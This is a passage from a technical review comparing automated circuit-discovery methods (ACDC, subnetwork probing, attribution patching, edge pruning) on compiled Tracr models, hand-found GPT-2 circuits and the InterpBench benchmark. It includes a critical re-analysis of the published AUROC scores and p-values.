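Finally, learning a mask for every edge means fitting many parameters on a few prompts, which risks overfitting. Bhaskar and colleagues trained more than 30,000 masks for IOI on 200 examples. They recognized this risk and, unlike earlier work, evaluated circuits on prompts not used in the search. Training may also produce a circuit that the model does not normally use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a trained model's weights, which destroys its ability to do the task, and then searching the shuffled model for a circuit that imitates the original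 model. SP succeeded to some extent, more so with zero ablation than with counterfactual ablation.

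## The first comparisons: compiled programs and hand-found circuits

Comparing search methods requires circuits whose edges are already known, and in 2023 researchers began using compiled programs and hand-found circuits for this purpose. In January, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. In April, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, node SP and an older gradient score on two compiled programs and three circuits that other researchers had found by hand. In October, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same three hand-found circuits.

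### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe transformer computations. Each RASP variable is a list with one value per position in the text. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, much as an MLP does. For each position, a select operation marks which positions to read from, and an aggregate operation averages a variable over the marked positions. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

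The first test program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input a, x, b, x it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | x | b | x |
| Is it "x"? (elementwise) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average up to here (select and aggregate) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

Tracr compiles such a program in several steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
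2. List every value that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into a ready-made MLP block and each select–aggregate pair into an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and write out the weights.

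For the running fraction, an MLP in the first layer computes whether each token is "x", and a head in the second layer takes the average. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing and exist only because every layer must have both parts. In Lindner and colleagues' example, the residual stream is 14 numbers wide. Twelve hold the input embedding, one holds the "x" indicator, and one holds the result.

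The second program reverses a list, so that 0, 3, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 0. A natural way to write it is to count the tokens, n, and have position i (counting from 0) copy the token at position n − 1 − i. With four tokens, position 0 copies from position 3. Counting takes an attention block and an MLP, subtraction takes another MLP, and copying takes a final head. This fits the three-layer model that Conmy and colleagues tested. Unlike the running fraction, this program needs heads that can attend to later positions.

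The known circuits have 10 edges for the running fraction and 15 for the reversal. Scores on these models are coarse because missing one edge lowers the true positive rate by 0.10 for the running fraction and about 0.07 for the reversal.

### Two borrowed methods and three hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues took both of ACDC's competitors from work with other aims. Michel, Levy and Neubig devised head importance scoring (HISP) in 2019 to decide which attention heads to delete from a model. They multiplied each head's output by a factor, normally 1, and measured how fast the loss changed as the factor moved. Conmy and colleagues replaced the loss with a metric F, allowed counterfactual as well as zero replacement, and extended the score to MLPs and to each head's query, key and value:

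importance of C = average over prompts of |(C's original output − C's counterfactual output) · (gradient of F at C's output)|.

The method keeps the k highest-scoring components and every edge between them. Its scores rely on the slope at a single point, so saturation can distort them, just as it distorts EAP's scores.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used the original SP to look for information such as parts of speech, and found it more accurate than a small MLP classifier of the same complexity. Their version gives each weight its own mask (*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, 2025), and a mask of zero sets the weight to zero.

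Conmy and colleagues dropped SP's classifier, adopted ACDC's objective and ablation, and moved the masks from weights to the outputs of whole components. They also replaced the original learning rate schedule with a constant rate. The modified SP matches ACDC fairly closely, except that it selects nodes rather than edges.

The hand-found circuits came from three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. IOI and Greater-Than use GPT-2 small, and Docstring uses a four-layer model without MLPs. In Greater-Than, the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In Conmy and colleagues' versions, the circuits contain 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than and 37 for Docstring.

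### What the first comparison found

The AUROC values below are for edges. "Task" means that the search used the task's own metric: logit difference for IOI and Docstring, probability difference for Greater-Than, and squared error for the compiled programs, whose outputs are not probability distributions.

| Circuit | Metric | ACDC, counterfactual | SP, counterfactual | HISP, counterfactual | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
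|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Docstring | Task | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
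| Running fraction | Task | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reversal | Task | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With the KL divergence and counterfactual ablation, ACDC came first on all three language tasks. Its lead over SP was small, between 0.045 and 0.047 on each task. Conmy and colleagues recommend this setting, and their claim that ACDC is the best method overall is based on it.

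Using the task metric changes the ranking. SP clearly beat ACDC on Greater-Than and IOI, and averaged 0.820 over the three language tasks, compared with 0.674 for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues also scored the methods on nodes instead of edges, to be fairer to SP and HISP. On nodes, with the task metric and counterfactual ablation, SP beat ACDC on all five circuits, though on Docstring only by 0.941 to 0.938.

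ACDC's score dropped partly because a circuit can do the task better than the full model. Some searches on IOI returned circuits with a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The IOI circuit includes negative name movers, heads that lower the correct answer's logit. A search that maximises the logit difference removes them, so their edges count as missed when the circuit is compared with the answer key. SP can also raise the logit difference by removing these heads, and its IOI score fell too. It is less clear why SP's score on Greater-Than stayed about the same while ACDC's nearly halved.

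Zero ablation improved results on the compiled programs but worsened them almost everywhere else. ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. SP scored 1.000 on their nodes but 0.829 and 0.801 on their edges, so it ranked the right components first, and only the extra edges between them lowered its scores. On the language tasks, SP's edge scores with the KL divergence fell to between 0.163 and 0.486.

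Values that low come partly from the pessimistic way of joining the points from separate runs, and do not mean that a method ranked the edges backwards. Suppose every run on the reversal program returned the same three of its 15 true edges and no false ones. The curve would stay at a height of 3/15 until the false positive rate reached 1, giving an area of 0.2. With curves built this way, a random guess no longer scores 0.5, and a method that never returns a large circuit can score far below that.

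Counterfactual ablation has a particular problem with the reversal program, because much of what the program computes depends only on positions. Two different lists share the same positions, so swapping activations between them leaves the position information intact. Conmy and colleagues noticed that their search missed every component of this kind, so they scrambled the position embeddings in the counterfactual inputs. That may not have been enough, because if the two lists are equally long, the token count is the same in both, and ablating the edges that carry it still changes nothing.

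The HISP columns may be unreliable. With the task metric, all of HISP's scores match to three decimals under the two ablations, although its formula should give different numbers. Both tables may report the same runs. It is also unclear what HISP measured with the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero when the model is intact.

The main text does not quite match the tables either. It lists the reversal program among the tasks where ACDC beat both competitors, but the table gives ACDC 0.200 and HISP 0.577. The main set-up uses KL divergence for language tasks, squared error for compiled programs, and counterfactual ablation throughout. ACDC averages 0.717 over the five circuits in this set-up, HISP 0.709 and SP 0.657. ACDC therefore leads HISP, the crudest method in the comparison, by only 0.008. The appendix makes a weaker claim than the main text, describing the evidence on ACDC against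 SP as mixed.

In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) went further and judged ACDC's results poor next to SP's, citing averages of 0.596 and 0.692. The tables above do not yield those averages, which may come from another version of the paper. Atkinson credits the paper mainly with showing that circuit search can be automated and that the algorithms can be scored against known circuits, a broader point that doesn't depend on the averages.

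Conmy and colleagues ran one more comparison, which did not require a known correct circuit. They searched for induction circuits in a two-layer model with 305 edges and measured the KL divergence on held-out text. For circuits of more than 20 edges, ACDC produced all the best trade-offs between size and divergence, but its advantage was slight.

### EAP enters the comparison

Syed and colleagues kept the three hand-found circuits and dropped the compiled programs. They ran EAP with the task metrics, and ACDC with both the task metrics and the KL divergence. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. The paper shows these results as curves, without AUROC values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

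"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but it did not test SP. It relied on Conmy and colleagues' finding that ACDC beats SP. That finding holds for the KL divergence, but with the task metric, SP beats ACDC on two of the three tasks. The finding therefore cannot support a general ranking of EAP above SP.

EAP's success is surprising because its estimates of individual effects were poor. On Docstring, the estimates correlated weakly with exact patching, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. The worst errors they examined all involved edges from the embeddings. They suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which would explain why the metric changes nonlinearly between them.

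The IOI scores give some idea of how a method can rank edges well without measuring them well. Only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25, so a large positive or negative score was good evidence that an edge belonged to the circuit. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, and edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive ones. Small scores were much less informative, because edges from heads at earlier stages of the circuit, such as the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, had scores centred near zero.

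EAP probably benefits from taking absolute values, because it keeps edges from negative name movers, which get large scores of the "wrong" sign. ACDC with the logit difference removes these edges because the metric improves without them. The hand-found circuit includes the negative name movers, so some of EAP's advantage over that version of ACDC may come from how it handles signs rather than from its use of gradients.

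Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP returned for Docstring. This recovered the circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

### How far to trust compiled models

The correct circuit in a compiled model is known with certainty, but compiled models are unusual transformers. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they use only a small part of their activations for the task. Their features are never in superposition, meaning that no two share directions in the residual stream. For the running-fraction task, a histogram of one MLP's weights looks quite different in the compiled model than in a transformer trained on the same task.

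ACDC's two perfect scores were on compiled models, where a component with nothing to contribute outputs zeros, so zero is a neutral replacement. Zero often isn't neutral in a trained model, and ACDC with zero ablation scored between 0.447 and 0.539 on IOI. The perfect scores show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they provide little reason to use zero ablation on a language model.

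Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation. They also tried to make the models more realistic by using a trained projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed the model for a sorting program, the new model was almost perfectly accurate even though its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It had apparently switched to a different encoding of each token's target position. The program no longer described the model exactly, so making the model more realistic had removed some of the certainty that made compiled models useful.

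### How far to trust hand-found circuits

Unlike compiled programs, hand-found circuits come from trained models, but nobody knows whether these circuits are correct. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each of their three reference circuits performs when the rest of the model is ablated.

| Circuit | Edges in the key | Full model | Key alone | KL divergence of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (logit difference) | 1,041 | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
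| Greater-Than (probability difference) | 262 | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring (logit difference) | 37 | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The Docstring key fails at its task, since on average it favours a wrong answer. Its discoverers had tested a set of heads with all their connections. The key's 37 edges are the ones they thought most important, but they had no software to test them. ACDC, run with the logit difference, found a circuit of 98 edges that scores 0.32, close to the full model. At least 61 of those edges are outside the key and count as false positives, even though ACDC's circuit does the task and the key doesn't. ACDC's highest score on any hand-found circuit, 0.982, was on Docstring, so it measures agreement with a circuit that doesn't work.

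The other two keys involved guesswork too. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of heads with connections between the groups. To get edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The published Greater-Than circuit included so many edges into the queries of certain heads that they would have made up more than half of the key, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from the early MLPs.

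Mistakes of this sort limit how high a method can score. If a fifth of a key's edges are idle, a perfect method would rank the other four-fifths first and scatter the idle ones at random among the rest of the graph. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The loss of 0.1 is twice the gap between ACDC and SP in the main set-up, but the mistakes can change the order of the two methods only if the key favours one of them.

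The reference circuit for IOI probably favours SP and HISP, because both methods return every edge between the nodes they keep, and the reference circuit's edges were largely chosen the same way. ACDC's measured lead on IOI with the KL divergence would then be, if anything, an underestimate.

Comparing methods against the IOI circuit may also favor EAP. Wang and colleagues found that circuit with path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* describes as changing one path through the model and leaving the rest untouched. EAP estimates the effect of a very similar change. Masks are trained with many other edges ablated, so they could find a circuit that works equally well but differs from one found through single interventions.

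### Which findings hold up

None of these objections undermines the finding that scores are sensitive to the ablation and the metric. SP's score on IOI fell from 0.823 to 0.486 when only the ablation changed, and ACDC's score on Greater-Than fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when only the metric changed. Each comparison used the same model and the same reference circuit, so errors in the reference circuit are unlikely to explain drops this large.

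There is also good evidence that automated search can find the core of a hand-found circuit with few false positives. In one run on IOI, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. On Greater-Than, it returned 68 of the graph's 32,000 edges, all known from earlier work, and found all five component types.

Recall was much weaker. ACDC recovered nine heads, about a third of the IOI circuit, and 68 edges, about a quarter of the hand-found Greater-Than circuit, although a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports that it rediscovered both circuits completely. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold far enough to recover negative name movers on IOI, the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented in the original study. Those heads could be false positives, or the original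 study could be incomplete.

EAP roughly matched ACDC or did somewhat better on three imperfect reference circuits, using two forward passes and one backward pass. That was reason enough to try it first on a new task. But three curves, without a direct test of SP, can't establish the EAP paper's claim that it outperforms every earlier method.

The 2023 results on learned masks support only the claim that ACDC recovered edges slightly better than node SP when both used the KL divergence and counterfactual ablation. Gupta and colleagues later found that ACDC outperformed node SP more clearly on trained models with known circuits. Neither 2023 paper tested masks on individual edges, though Conmy and colleagues suggested an edge-based SP as a possible improvement. Bhaskar and colleagues later ran edge pruning, a method of this kind, on the same two Tracr programs.

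## InterpBench: trained transformers with known circuits

InterpBench is meant to combine the certainty of a compiled circuit with the realism of a trained model. Gupta and colleagues choose a circuit in advance and then train a transformer to use it. In July 2024, the benchmark had 17 models, 16 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues later added 10 models from further programs of their own and 59 from TracrBench, which brought the total to 86. Their comparison of search methods covers only the 16 original Tracr-based models.

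### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

The training method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT uses a high-level model, which supplies the circuit, and a low-level model, which is the transformer being trained. Here the high-level model is a Tracr transformer. The researcher pairs each head or MLP in the high-level circuit with a component of the low-level model. Paired low-level components are called aligned, and the rest are called unaligned.

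Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. Both models run on the base input, but one aligned component in each takes the value it has on the source input, which is counterfactual ablation of a node. The loss penalises any difference between the two models' outputs, so the low-level component has to carry the same information as the high-level component it is aligned with.

IIT never intervenes on unaligned components, so its loss can be zero even when they affect the output. Suppose that the program computes 3x + 2 and that the aligned component a carries 3x. Two unaligned components carry b = x and c = −x, and the model outputs a + b + c + 2. Since b and c cancel, the output is correct on every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, replacing a with its source value gives 9 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 11, which matches the program, so the IIT loss is zero. But replacing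 b alone gives 3 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 7 instead of 5. The ground-truth circuit excludes b, so a search method that correctly detected its effect would be marked as producing a false positive.

Geiger and colleagues argued that when the loss is zero, the high-level model is a valid abstraction of the network. Gupta later pointed out that their proof considers only interventions on aligned components.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes this gap with an additional loss. It trains the low-level model on three:

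- The IIT loss swaps an aligned component in both models and compares their outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps an unaligned component in the low-level model and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input.
- The behaviour loss runs the low-level model without intervention and compares its output with the correct one.

In the example, the strictness loss compares 7 with 5 and pushes b towards a constant value.

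For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues took a separate gradient step for each loss. They gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continued until, on held-out inputs, swapping an aligned component always gave the program's output and swapping an unaligned one never changed the output. The low-level models have up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and each of the three steps in its circuit corresponds to an entire layer.

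### How well the models follow their circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested each component by swapping it and counting how often the model's output changed. For the two tasks with numerical outputs, they counted a change of 0.05 or more. In the 16 main models, nearly all unaligned components had an effect of zero, and the largest effect was 9%. InterpBench's labels are much cleaner than those for the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where they ran the same test. Heads in that circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average and components outside it 0.9%, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP, which the usual answer key leaves out of the circuit, changed the output 99.9% of the time.

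Other ablations give less reassuring results. In Case 4, which compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens so far, zero-ablating the median unaligned component changed the output on 75% of inputs. This may be because zero ablation, unlike swapping, removes constant contributions.

Ablating all the unaligned components at once is a harder test. With mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% across the 14 classification models, but was 52.5% and 0% for the two numerical models. The 0%, for Case 3, is partly due to the strict tolerance of 0.05, since 84% of that model's outputs stayed within 0.25 of the original. But an error of 0.25 is large when the task is to output a fraction between 0 and 1.

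Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once takes a model too far from its normal activations. Another possible reason is that the strictness loss swapped only one unaligned component at a time, so several of them could still affect the output together. For the 69 later models, they gave each unaligned component a 50% chance of being swapped and swapped all the chosen ones at once. They did this to discourage backup behaviour, in which unaligned components become active when others are ablated. They also summed the three losses into one, which made training more stable.

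Unaligned components could distort the comparison if they matter jointly in the main models. ACDC and learned masks look for a circuit that works with everything else ablated, so they might rightly keep some edges that the answer key counts as false. How often this happened is unknown, because the test used mean ablation and swapped values may do less damage. The later models seem less prone to this problem. On ten of them, Geng and colleagues found that the known circuit gave the full model's answers on 97.3% to 100% of new prompts under counterfactual ablation.

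### Evidence that the models are realistic

To test realism, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" transformers on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning. They ran ACDC on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. If ACDC behaves similarly on two models, their accuracy should rise and fall at similar thresholds. Over five tasks, the average correlation with the natural model was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones.

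InterpBench also compares the distribution of weights in Case 3. The KL divergence between the weight histograms was 6.87 for the compiled and natural models, and 0.16 for the SIIT and natural models. Circuits also seem harder to find in SIIT models than in compiled ones. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the SIIT model in all but five cases.

SIIT models are therefore more realistic than compiled ones, but the evidence is fairly narrow. A histogram ignores how the weights are arranged, and the correlations depend on ACDC alone. All the models in these tests also had the compiled model's architecture, without the benchmark models' additional heads. Plain IIT models came slightly closer to natural ones on both measures, with a correlation of 0.86 and a divergence of 0.12. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion. Still,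 SIIT's strictness could plausibly make models less realistic, since natural models contain components that affect a task slightly without belonging to its main mechanism.

### ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, node SP, edge SP, EAP and EAP-IG. They varied ACDC's threshold and SP's penalty to get circuits of different sizes. They trained SP's masks for 3,000 epochs and averaged EAP-IG's gradients over ten points. SIIT does not control whether a head uses its query, key or value to perform its function, so they merged the three into one node in both the found and known circuits before computing edge AUROC.

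InterpBench presents the AUROC values as box plots and gives p-values and effect sizes for each pair of methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen score of one method is higher than a randomly chosen score of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. In the paper, an effect counts as small above 0.56, medium above 0.64 and large above 0.71. The table lists the stronger method of each pair first.

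| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 |
| Edge SP over EAP | 0.00003 | 0.887 |
| Node SP over EAP | 0.0002 | 0.844 |
| ACDC over node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP-IG over node SP | 0.001 | 0.684 |
| Edge SP over node SP | 0.016 | 0.645 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG over edge SP | 0.31 | 0.514 |

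EAP did much worse than every other method, and node SP did worse than the remaining three. ACDC did much better than node SP, whereas the 2023 results comparing the two were mixed.

The ranking of ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP is much less clear. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than edge SP but statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. The effect sizes don't support that contrast. The effect size for ACDC over edge SP is 0.541, which is below the cut-off for a small effect, and the effect size for ACDC over EAP-IG is slightly larger, at 0.555.

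### Checking the p-values

The paper names its test as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two methods' scores as unrelated groups. With 16 scores in each group there are 256 cross-pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which one method scores higher. It therefore equals 256 times the effect size. For ACDC and edge SP,

U = 256 × 0.541 ≈ 138.5.

If the methods were equally good, U would average 128, with a standard deviation of √(16 × 16 × 33/12) ≈ 26.5. The observed value of 138.5 is (138.5 − 128)/26.5 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.7, not 0.028. For ACDC and node SP, the same calculation gives about 0.02 instead of 0.0004.

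The published p-values are also in the wrong order for a U-test. With equal group sizes and few ties, a larger effect must have a smaller p-value, but edge SP's lead over EAP has a smaller p-value than ACDC's larger lead.

The published p-values fit a signed-rank test, though this is a reconstruction from the tables and the paper doesn't state it. The test takes the difference between the two methods on each model, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks of those that favour the weaker method. If the methods are equally good, each of the 16 differences is equally likely to go either way, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/65,536 = 0.000031, which matches the published value for edge SP and EAP. Four other published values match 4, 10, 28 and 1,016 divided by 65,536.

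When two methods tie on some models, statistical software commonly drops those models and uses a normal approximation. This approximation reproduces the published p-value of 0.028417 for ACDC against edge SP if they tie on six models and the ranks in edge SP's favour add up to 6. Only one to three of the ten remaining ranks can add up to 6, so edge SP would have won on one to three models and ACDC on seven to nine. The approximation also matches the published p-values for ACDC against EAP-IG and for EAP-IG against edge SP if each comparison has four ties.

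If the reconstruction is right, the paper used a suitable test but misnamed it. Some circuits are harder to find than others, and comparing the methods on the same model removes this variation. In that case, ACDC's lead over edge SP would be fairly consistent but small compared with the differences between models.

A further problem is that the paper makes ten comparisons. If no methods differed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Three standard corrections give different results for the contested pairs:

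| Comparison | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC over node SP | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Edge SP over node SP | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.085 | 0.036 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false finding among the ten comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. ACDC's lead over node SP is significant under all three corrections, but its lead over edge SP is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg. Applying Holm's correction to only the four comparisons that involve ACDC still gives an adjusted p-value of 0.057 for edge SP.

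### Small gradients and other explanations

Gupta and colleagues inspected the models by hand and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. This might explain why SP and EAP, which rely on gradients, scored lower than ACDC, which measures the effects of actual interventions. But edge SP and EAP-IG also rely on gradients, and both scored close to ACDC. Small gradients alone would not worsen EAP's results either, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave its ranking of edges unchanged.

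A more specific explanation is that the methods used different loss functions. On classification tasks, ACDC and both versions of SP used the KL divergence from the full model, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is that probability. When p is 99.99%, the slope is only −0.0001, and the model is almost at the minimum of the loss, much as an intact model is at the minimum of its KL divergence from itself. EAP's scores then depend mainly on the few prompts where p is lower.

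EAP-IG largely avoids this problem because it also measures slopes at blended inputs, where the model is less certain, which would explain its large lead over EAP. The logit difference, which Syed and colleagues used for EAP on IOI, would also avoid the problem, because its slope with respect to the logits doesn't depend on the model's confidence. So EAP's last place may be due more to the use of cross-entropy on very confident models than to EAP in general.

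It is less clear that small gradients would hurt learned masks. Early in training, the penalty might outweigh the KL divergence and remove useful edges from the circuit, but a smaller penalty could correct this, and the experiments covered a range of penalties.

A simpler explanation for node SP is that Gupta and colleagues converted its nodes into edges, as Conmy and colleagues had done, which adds false edges. A circuit that runs from the input through three components to the output has four edges, but its five nodes have ten possible edges between them, so even a perfect choice of nodes adds six false edges. In a graph of 30 edges, 26 are outside the circuit, so six false edges give a false positive rate of 23%. In a graph of 1,000 edges, the rate would be 0.6%. The penalty is therefore largest in small models like these. Scoring both methods on nodes, as Conmy and colleagues did, would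 help show how much of ACDC's lead over node SP comes from the conversion.

Case 33, in which the model decides whether each token's length is odd or even, is an exception to the general ranking because every method except EAP did better than ACDC. Gupta and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The circuit probably contains just one component, since one MLP can process each token separately, and the smallest and largest effects they report for components in the circuit are identical under each of the three ablations. With so few true edges, one misplaced edge can change the AUROC a lot, so the result may not reflect a general weakness of ACDC.

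In seven other models, the smallest effect also equals the largest, so half of the comparison may use circuits with a single component. This would help explain the exact ties, since two methods can easily both get a perfect score on such a circuit. It would also make these eight models a poor test of how well a method handles interactions between components.

### Tests on the enlarged benchmark

Geng and colleagues ran edge SP, ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on ten of the 69 later InterpBench models. They chose the classification models with the largest circuits among those that passed their checks. The table shows how often the circuits each method found, which were the same size as the known circuits, gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

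| Method | Average agreement over ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Edge SP | 98.2% | 93.9% | 99.97% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| EAP | 86.7% | 25.8% | 99.7% |

EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten models. Edge SP beat ACDC on six and lost on four, which is consistent with the original comparison's weak evidence for a difference between them. But these results measure behaviour, so they do not show which method recovers edges best.

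The set-up may also have put edge SP at a disadvantage. Geng and colleagues trained it for at most 300 updates with a single penalty weight. They then ranked the edges by their trained mask parameters and kept the highest-ranked ones up to the required size, although they had not trained the masks for that size. EAP's low average comes from two models, on which it scored 59% and 26%. For attribution on these models they used the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero when the model is intact, so it is unclear what EAP's scores measured.

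Their work also raises a doubt about InterpBench's edge labels. When they kept only the edges listed in the benchmark, the circuit could lose contributions that its nodes make in the benchmark's own node-level evaluation. So they kept every outgoing edge of each node, which increased the number of edges from 30 to 587 for one model. Many of the added edges may do nothing, but SIIT swaps whole components and never a single edge, so training tests the listed edges only indirectly. The edge labels used to compute edge AUROC are therefore less certain than the node labels.

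*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. The paper compared it with EAP and EAP-IG on the same 16 main models and the IOI model. The score was the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that one would have to add or remove to turn the found circuit into the known one. EAP-IG averaged 2.98, CircuitLasso 3.16 and EAP 3.61. Missing edges made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors and 72% of EAP's.

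EAP is much closer to EAP-IG here than in the AUROC comparison. This may be because this distance is computed on a single circuit, while AUROC covers the whole ranking, including edges that no reasonable cut-off would keep. Yin and colleagues leave a comparison with mask methods to future work.

### The limits of one-task models

Each InterpBench model is tiny and performs one task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results may not carry over to larger models, but they argue that the benchmark still works as a minimum test because a method that cannot find the circuit here will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This argument is too strong if some failures come from the way the models were trained. EAP came last on InterpBench but roughly matched ACDC on hand-found circuits in language models. If very confident predictions caused its failure, EAP might work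 better on a larger model whose predictions are less confident.

Gupta, the paper's first author, has since become more pessimistic about the benchmark. He writes that it turned out not to be useful because the approach doesn't scale. Even the Tracr models took too long to get right, he says, and the number of interventions grows explosively if one adds complexity naively. He calls SP's results "underwhelming".

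InterpBench may underestimate the benefit of joint training for learned masks because its models contain few components that back each other up or cancel out. Joint training should help most when such components are present. SIIT's strictness loss trains the model not to rely on unaligned components, which removes cancelling pairs such as b and c in the example above. The later version of the loss also discourages backups. Backup and cancelling components are common in language models, and those outside a circuit also perform other tasks.

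## Edge pruning and uniform gradient sampling on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has the backup and cancelling components that InterpBench models mostly lack, so it is a better test of whether training masks jointly helps. Two papers from 2024 report that learned masks clearly beat ACDC and EAP on this model. Bhaskar and colleagues were testing their own method, edge pruning, and Li and Janson were testing theirs, UGS. Neither paper compares edge pruning with UGS.

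### Four tasks with separate test prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning, ACDC and EAP on four tasks. Two are versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template, as in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, and the other with 30. The third is Greater-Than. In the fourth, the model has to continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she".

| Task | Training prompts | Test prompts | Task score |
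|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 1 template | 50 | 50 | logit difference |
| IOI, 30 templates | 200 | 36,084 | logit difference |
| Greater-Than | 150 | 12,240 | probability difference |
| Gendered pronouns | 150 | 378 | logit difference |

All three methods used counterfactual ablation. The altered prompt kept the template but took its names or years from another example chosen at random. The main score was the KL divergence from the full model on the test prompts. Circuit sparsity ranged from roughly 93% to 99.5%, or from about 2,300 edges down to about 160 in GPT-2 small.

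### Where edge pruning's lead is large

Edge pruning had a clearly lower KL divergence than both comparison methods on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates, especially at high sparsity. On IOI, it found a circuit of roughly 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) that matched the model as closely as ACDC's circuit of roughly 1,040 edges (96.8% sparsity) and performed the task equally well.

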